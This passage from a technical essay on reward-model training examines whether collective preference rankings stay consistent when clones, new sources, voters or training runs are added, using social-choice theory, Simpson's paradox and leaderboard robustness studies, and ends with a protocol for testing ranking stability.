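The repair is to count opponents by how distinctive they are. Procaccia and colleagues give each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. Each comparison in the Bradley-Terry loss is then multiplied by the weights of both responses. The result ranks responses by a weighted share of wins,

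$$\sum_{y} w(y)\, P(x \succ y).$$

In the last column of the table, A and B each have a weight of 1/3, and C and its copy each have 1/6, which restores the original averages.

For copies that aren't exact, suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each response, so the possible responses form a square. Responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a new response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of about 0.395, and the weight of the response at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. Together they have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the response at (1, 1) alone, and the increase is smaller for closer copies. How the two divide the weight makes little difference, because they have nearly the same record against the other responses. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit meets their requirement if annotators' rewards change gradually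 across the space and the data cover every pair.

Procaccia and colleagues trained reward models on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. After standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score. When they added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art scored highest instead. With the weighted fit, the averages for the three topics stayed roughly the same. Each description appeared in only one comparison, as in typical preference data, so the weighting worked even though the theorem's conditions weren't met. They designed the example to show the problem and don't claim that clones are common in real datasets.

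The weights depend on how one defines the space of possible responses. The case study used a cube in the embedding space, but few points in such a cube correspond to text that someone might write. Other choices of space gave similar results, but a developer has no obvious way to pick the right one. Distance between embeddings may also be a poor guide to difference in value, since one wrong digit can ruin an answer without moving its embedding far.

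Weighting doesn't fix the five-voter example either. Voting theorists call alternatives clones if no voter ranks anything else between them, so C is a clone of B, because all five voters rank the two next to each other. If we give A half of the weight and B and C a quarter each, B still has a weighted share of 57.5%, compared with 55% for A. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that people who value two responses almost equally choose between them almost at random. If the five voters had split evenly between B and C, B would have 4.5 wins instead of 7, and A would stay ahead even without weights. But when C is a copy of B with an obvious typo, everyone may prefer B, and each such copy gives B another opponent that it easily beats. The maximal lottery still picks A, because A beats both B and C.

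### When the new response is evidence

Some changes of order don't break Arrow's condition. If C is a correct proof, reading it may show annotators an error in A, and they may then prefer B when they compare the two again. Since their direct votes have changed, the collective order should be free to change too. Repeating the direct comparison after adding C distinguishes this case from a reversal caused by the aggregator.

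When A and B have been compared only a few times, comparisons with C can help show which is better, even though no vote between A and B has changed. If two responses are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning at least 3 of 5 comparisons, so A's lead over B could easily be luck. If the labels reflect one ranking plus noise, B's 5 to 0 record against C is good evidence that B is better than A, and ranking B first is reasonable. With 5,000 voters in the same proportions, the fitted scores would be identical, but this justification would no longer hold. Equally good responses would almost never split 3,000 to 2,000 by chance, so a fit that predicts A wins 42% of the time, when it won 60%, is evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these voters.

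Near-copies can be informative for the same reason. If A beats B in their only comparison but then loses eight of ten comparisons with paraphrases of B, B should probably move above A. Procaccia and colleagues allow for this by applying their requirement only to data that already reflect the population's true preferences. When each response appears only once in a dataset, most of what a developer can learn about it comes from paraphrases, so a method that ignored them would waste labels.

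With large samples, the best remaining argument for the reversal is that it reflects strength of preference. Sana and colleagues describe a weaker form of Arrow's condition, by the economist Eric Maskin, that lets the order of A and B depend also on how many alternatives each voter ranks between them. The three voters who prefer A rank nothing between A and B, while the two who prefer B put C in between, which suggests that they see a wider gap. Maskin uses the weaker condition to single out the Borda count, and on his view the voters' rankings of C provide information about A and B that a direct vote can't.

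But the apparent width of the gap between two responses depends on which other responses are in the data. If we add a fourth response D, the three voters might rank A, D, B, C and the two might rank B, C, A, D. Both groups now rank a response between A and B, and everyone prefers A to D. A has 11 wins and B has 9, so A is back in first place. Anyone who chooses which responses to add could therefore choose the winner without changing any votes between A and B.

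So counting the alternatives between two responses measures strength of preference only if the responses are spread evenly over the range of quality that people care about. Similarity weights are meant to approximate such a spread, but they are based on the distance between texts. A developer who wants the ranking to reflect strength of preference could instead ask annotators how much better one response is than another, which doesn't depend on what else is in the pool.

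## Do earlier agreements survive more data and more sources?

Pooled data can rank B above A even when every source ranks A above B and every label is correct. The same reversal can happen when contexts supply different comparisons. In this constructed example, A is a detailed answer, B is a brief one and C is a refusal. Annotators compared A and B only with C, never with each other.

| | A beats C | B beats C |
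|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Source 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Pooled | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

In each source alone, A ranks above B because it wins a larger share of its comparisons with C. In the pooled data B wins the larger share, so a Bradley-Terry fit to all 220 comparisons ranks B above A and gives B an 84% chance of beating A.

### Why pooling reverses the order

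The two sources disagree about refusals. Source 1 rarely prefers C, but source 2 usually does. Most of B's comparisons came from source 1 and most of A's from source 2, so the pooled shares mainly reflect which source judged each response.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, prove that it can't happen if each source has equal numbers of both comparisons, even if one source is much larger than the other. If each source had 100 comparisons of each kind and the win rates were unchanged, A would win 120 of 200 and B would win 100 of 200. The reversal also can't happen if either response has the same win rate in both sources.

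Uneven sampling is harmless if the sources have the same scores, not just the same order. Pooling adds the sources' log-likelihoods, so scores that fit each source best also fit the pool best. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many earlier results showing that Bradley-Terry fitting recovers the true scores when all the data follow a single Bradley-Terry model. Here C's score differs between the two sources, so no single set of scores fits both.

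A significance test would not reveal the problem, because the pooled gap between B and A is more than five standard errors from zero. The order that both sources support is much less certain, because each source has only ten comparisons for one of the responses.

Collecting more data may remove the reversal or bring it back. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay construct a growing dataset in which the reversal appears and disappears without end, so even if one refit keeps the agreed order, the next refit may reverse it.

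Sometimes the pooled order is the right one. Suppose the same numbers come from a single group of annotators, and the rows separate those who finished reading A or B from those who gave up. B is short, so 100 of its 110 readers finished it, but only 10 of A's 110 readers did. Whether an annotator finishes is then an effect of the response, and B's lead is real, since a randomly chosen annotator is more likely to prefer B to C than to prefer A to C. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay argue that either order can be right for the same table, depending on the question and on facts outside the table. A developer therefore needs to know how each source came to judge its particular responses.

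### Repairing the pooled fit

If the sources are separate groups of annotators, one fix is to give C a separate score for each source while A and B keep the same scores across sources. Another is to reweight the labels so that each source counts equally in both comparisons.

| Fit | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 16% |
| Separate score for C in each source | 66% |
| Reweighted | 60% |

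The first repair assumes that the gap between A and B is the same in both sources. It also does not determine how to rank C for a user who belongs to neither group. Separate outputs for each source, like those Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested, relax the assumption, but they still require judgments from each source on each kind of response.

Reweighting keeps A ahead because it averages both responses' win rates with the same weights. It also adds noise, because each of the ten scarce labels now counts as much as ten of the others, and it doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking when there are more pairs. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) describes this kind of adjustment as a weighted sum of rankings expressed as probabilities, and links such sums to non-transitive preferences. If a supplier reports only percentages, the developer can't reweight by sample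 size. For these cases, *Reasoning in a Hierarchical System with Missing Group Size Information* (2018) proposes making comparisons across groups, which reduced reversals but didn't eliminate them.

The most direct fix is to ask people to compare A with B, since none of the 220 labels comes from that comparison. If 65% of people prefer A, its share in 100 such comparisons would typically be about three standard errors above 50%.

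### Merging groups of voters

Young introduced a voting theory axiom called reinforcement, which requires agreements to survive when groups of voters merge. If two separate groups share any winners, the merged group's winners must be exactly the shared ones.

Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, describe Young's result on which voting rules satisfy reinforcement. Young considered rules that treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and that let a large enough group outweigh any small one. Among these, the rules that satisfy reinforcement are exactly the scoring rules, which give each place on a ballot a fixed number of points and add them up. Scoring rules, such as the Borda count, satisfy reinforcement because an alternative with the most points in each group also has the most in total.

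No rule that always elects a Condorcet winner satisfies reinforcement. The short proof uses nine voters:

1. Two voters rank the alternatives A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The rule must pick at least one winner. Suppose it picks A (the other cases work the same way).
2. In a second group, two voters rank them A, C, B and one ranks them C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the rule picks A.
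3. Reinforcement now requires A to win among all nine voters. But C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so the rule must pick C alone.

The Borda count picks A from the merged group, with 11 wins to C's 10, although most voters prefer C to A. Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to show that the conflict occurs with eight voters but not with seven. If the rule must treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally, five voters are enough to produce the conflict.

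Separability requires that if two groups produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. The Kemeny rule satisfies this because it minimises total disagreement, and the combined group's total is the sum of the two groups' totals. But it fails the corresponding requirement for winners, because it always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists.

Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of the axiom too. If a lottery $\pi$ is maximal for two groups, it is also maximal for the merged group. Merging the groups adds their matrices of vote margins, so if $\pi^\top M_1 \pi'$ and $\pi^\top M_2 \pi'$ are nonnegative for every lottery $\pi'$, their sum is too. This guarantee applies only if the groups share a maximal lottery, and in the nine-voter example they don't. The first group's maximal lottery picks each response with probability 1/3 and the second group's always picks A, but the merged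 group's always picks C.

### When an extra voter backfires

Moulin's no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a better result by not voting. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner, gives a simple example. Suppose three voters rank A, C, B, four rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, B, A. B beats A by 5 to 3 but ties with C, so there is no Condorcet winner, and A wins on Borda score. Now add a voter who ranks A, B, C. B then beats both A and C by 5 to 4, so B wins. The new voter ranked A first, and A would have won without that vote.

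Moulin proved that with four or more alternatives, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is subject to the no-show paradox for some sets of votes. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that 12 voters are enough for this to happen, and that with four alternatives and at most 11 voters, some such rule avoids the paradox. The maximin rule picks the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is best. With three alternatives, it avoids the paradox if a fixed order breaks ties.

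The Borda count avoids it for any number of responses, again if a fixed order breaks ties. A new ballot gives more points to the responses it ranks higher, so it can only replace the winner with a response that the new voter prefers to the old winner.

Randomising also gives a new voter some protection. Let $p$ be a maximal lottery before the new voter votes, $q$ one afterwards, and $V$ the new voter's preference matrix. Then $q^\top M p \leq 0$ and $q^\top (M+V)\, p \geq 0$, so $q^\top V p \geq 0$. If we draw one response from each lottery, the new voter is at least as likely to prefer the one from $q$ as the one from $p$.

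### What Borda's guarantee leaves out

The pooled example breaks an agreement even though the Borda count satisfies reinforcement, because that theorem assumes complete ballots. A complete ballot compares every pair once, so merging groups averages every response's win share with the same weights. In the pooled example, the weights differ between responses, with 10 and 100 for A's shares of 90% and 30%, and 100 and 10 for B's shares of 80% and 20%.

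Uneven comparison counts can also produce something like the no-show paradox. Suppose A has won 11 of 100 comparisons with C and B has won 1 of 10, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A slightly above B. A new annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, which adds one comparison for each pair, and the new fit ranks B above A. B's second win over C raises B's score much more than A's twelfth raises A's, and the annotator's direct vote for A over B does not offset this.

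Complete ballots would prevent both problems if each response's score could be set independently. But they don't protect a reward model whose scores depend on shared parameters, because a linear fit can reverse a preference that every voter holds.

### How few votes change a leader

Another way to test an order is to remove data. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of comparisons whose removal changes the top of a leaderboard. Trying every subset is impossible with tens of thousands of votes, so they used an approximation:

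1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model and take the two language models on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place.
2. For each vote in the data, including votes on other language models, estimate how much the gap between the two scores would change without it. The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it needs no refitting.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a fixed share of the data.
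4. Refit the model exactly and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, try the next closest pair.

The exact refit confirms every change they report. The approximation can miss other changes, so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers below.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
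| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The further a vote's result is from the predicted probability, the more it affects the fit, so a loss to a much weaker model can count almost twice as much as a loss to an equal one.

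The result shows how close the top two models were, but not how often a leaderboard changes in practice. There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477, and a random choice would almost never have this effect. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also has only six models, so a wider gap between its top two is another possible reason.

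**The study's percentages don't carry over to reward models.** The study ranks language models, each of which appears in many leaderboard votes, whereas a response in a typical preference dataset appears in one comparison. In a reward model, the effect of removing a label also spreads through shared parameters, and computing it exactly requires retraining a large network.

A stable order can also be wrong. In the pooled example, neither source supports the pooled order of A and B, yet reversing it requires removing at least 58 comparisons. Removing six is enough to reverse source 1's order, and removing four is enough to reverse source 2's.

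### Near-certain preferences

An order is especially fragile when it rests on contests that one side almost always wins. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what a Bradley-Terry model predicts for a pair it has never seen. If the data cover only A against C and C against B, the model multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} \cdot \frac{p_{CB}}{1-p_{CB}}.$$

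In their example, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, which implies that A beats B 67% of the time. Suppose that two training runs learn slightly different values for A against C, 99.99% and 98.01%. By the formula, the first run gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B, and the second gives it 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The difference arises because a tiny change in a probability near 100% corresponds to a large change in the score gap. A 99% chance corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a 99.99% chance to a gap of 9.2. The prediction for A against B is calculated from the difference between their score gaps over C. Both responses almost always beat C, so comparing each with C is a poor way to tell which is better. If each were compared with C 100 times, A would lose once and B twice, so two more losses for A would put B ahead.

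If both known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the predicted probability would change more than twice as fast as one of the known ones in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. Such cases are probably more common in preference data that pair good responses with obviously bad ones. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the problem affects any smooth model that depends only on score differences. They see a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences accurately and weakening them to make unseen comparisons more stable.

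Xu and Kankanhalli tested the idea by training a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with direct preference optimisation. The training data compared a first animal with a second and the second with a third, but never the first with the third. The first beat the second 99% of the time, and they varied the second's win rate against the third from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The trained model's preference between the first and third animals jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a comparatively small change in the data. Some jumps occurred where the theory didn't predict them, which they tentatively attribute to existing biases in the language model and difficulties in training.

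### Retraining on the same or different data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models that had the same settings and were trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. On each of four RewardBench categories, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant added to every score.

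This is limited evidence of reversals, because ten models could rank every pair identically and still show varying gaps if they stretched the scores by different amounts. Banerjee and colleagues don't count how many pairs changed order. They also trained only one network, froze it, and gave each of the ten models its own final layer. Ten separately trained networks would probably differ more, because their features would differ too.

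Changing the mix of training responses can affect a reward model even if the labelling rule stays the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. They set every label with the same formula, which gave the two ratings weights of one-quarter and three-quarters, and varied only the correlation between the ratings across training sets. They then tested the models on pairs where the ratings were negatively correlated. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated ratings and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. If both models faced the same test pairs, they must have ordered at least 6.7% of them differently. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is not confined to extreme cases.

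Work on language models shows why a developer should also measure the effect of the random seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained language models on data with different shares of each political party's positions. Across three seeds, the typical standard deviation of the agreement score was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and training method. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar. A small difference between two fits may therefore come from the seed rather than the added source.

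### Adding members to an ensemble

An ensemble combines several reward models, most simply by averaging their scores. If every member, old and new, scores A above B, the average does too. But the average can go against the majority. If two members put A ahead by 1 and a third puts B ahead by 3, the average favors B. Members whose scores cover a wider range have more influence on the average, so a developer should put all the scores on a common scale first.

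Banerjee and colleagues make training more cautious by penalising a language model for raising the probability of a response, in proportion to the variance of the ensemble's scores for that response. In a simulation with three responses, this lowered the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. The simulation assumed that the variances were known and that errors on different responses were independent.

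However, penalising the variance of scores can override a unanimous preference. Suppose two reward models score A at 3 and 9, and B at 1 and 2. Both prefer A, but A's scores have a variance of 18, compared with 0.5 for B's. If the language model starts with an even split and the penalty has a strength of 1, the training objective moves it to about 75% B. The reward models disagree about how much better A is, and the penalty treats this as doubt about A itself. Recording how often the reward models disagree about which option in a pair is better would distinguish such doubt from disagreement about the size of the difference.

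### A protocol for added data and sources

A developer can test whether agreements survive as follows:

1. Fit each source separately and list the pairs that all of them rank the same way. Keep only pairs whose order is stable when one resamples that source's labels, and note which pairs annotators compared directly.
2. Train on the full data several times with different seeds. The share of listed pairs that change order between runs is the noise floor.
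3. Refit on random subsets of increasing size, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, and then again while adding one source at a time in different orders.
4. Leave out one source at a time. As a control, remove the same number of comparisons at random.
5. For every fit, count the listed pairs that it ranks against the sources' shared order, and record the size of the score gaps.

Testing on growing random subsets is not enough to show that a ranking is stable. In the pooled example, a random half of the data has roughly the same uneven mix of sources as the whole, so B will usually still rank above A and the order will look stable. But leaving out either source puts A back above B.

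Suppose there are 400 listed pairs. Changing the seed reverses 12 of them, removing comparisons at random reverses 14, and leaving out source 2 reverses 50. Most of those 50 reversals are then due to what source 2 contributes. If the full fit contradicted the shared order, the developer can refit with equal weights for each comparison within a source. Reversals that disappear came from uneven sampling, while any that remain point to shared parameters or weak links between responses. Comparing those pairs directly can help tell which.

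A developer can start by training only new final layers, which takes less compute than full retraining. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four GPUs to train their first reward model, but only 7 hours to train the ten final layers. Training only the final layers can't detect reversals caused by changes in the features, so the developer should fully retrain at least the models trained with a source left out.
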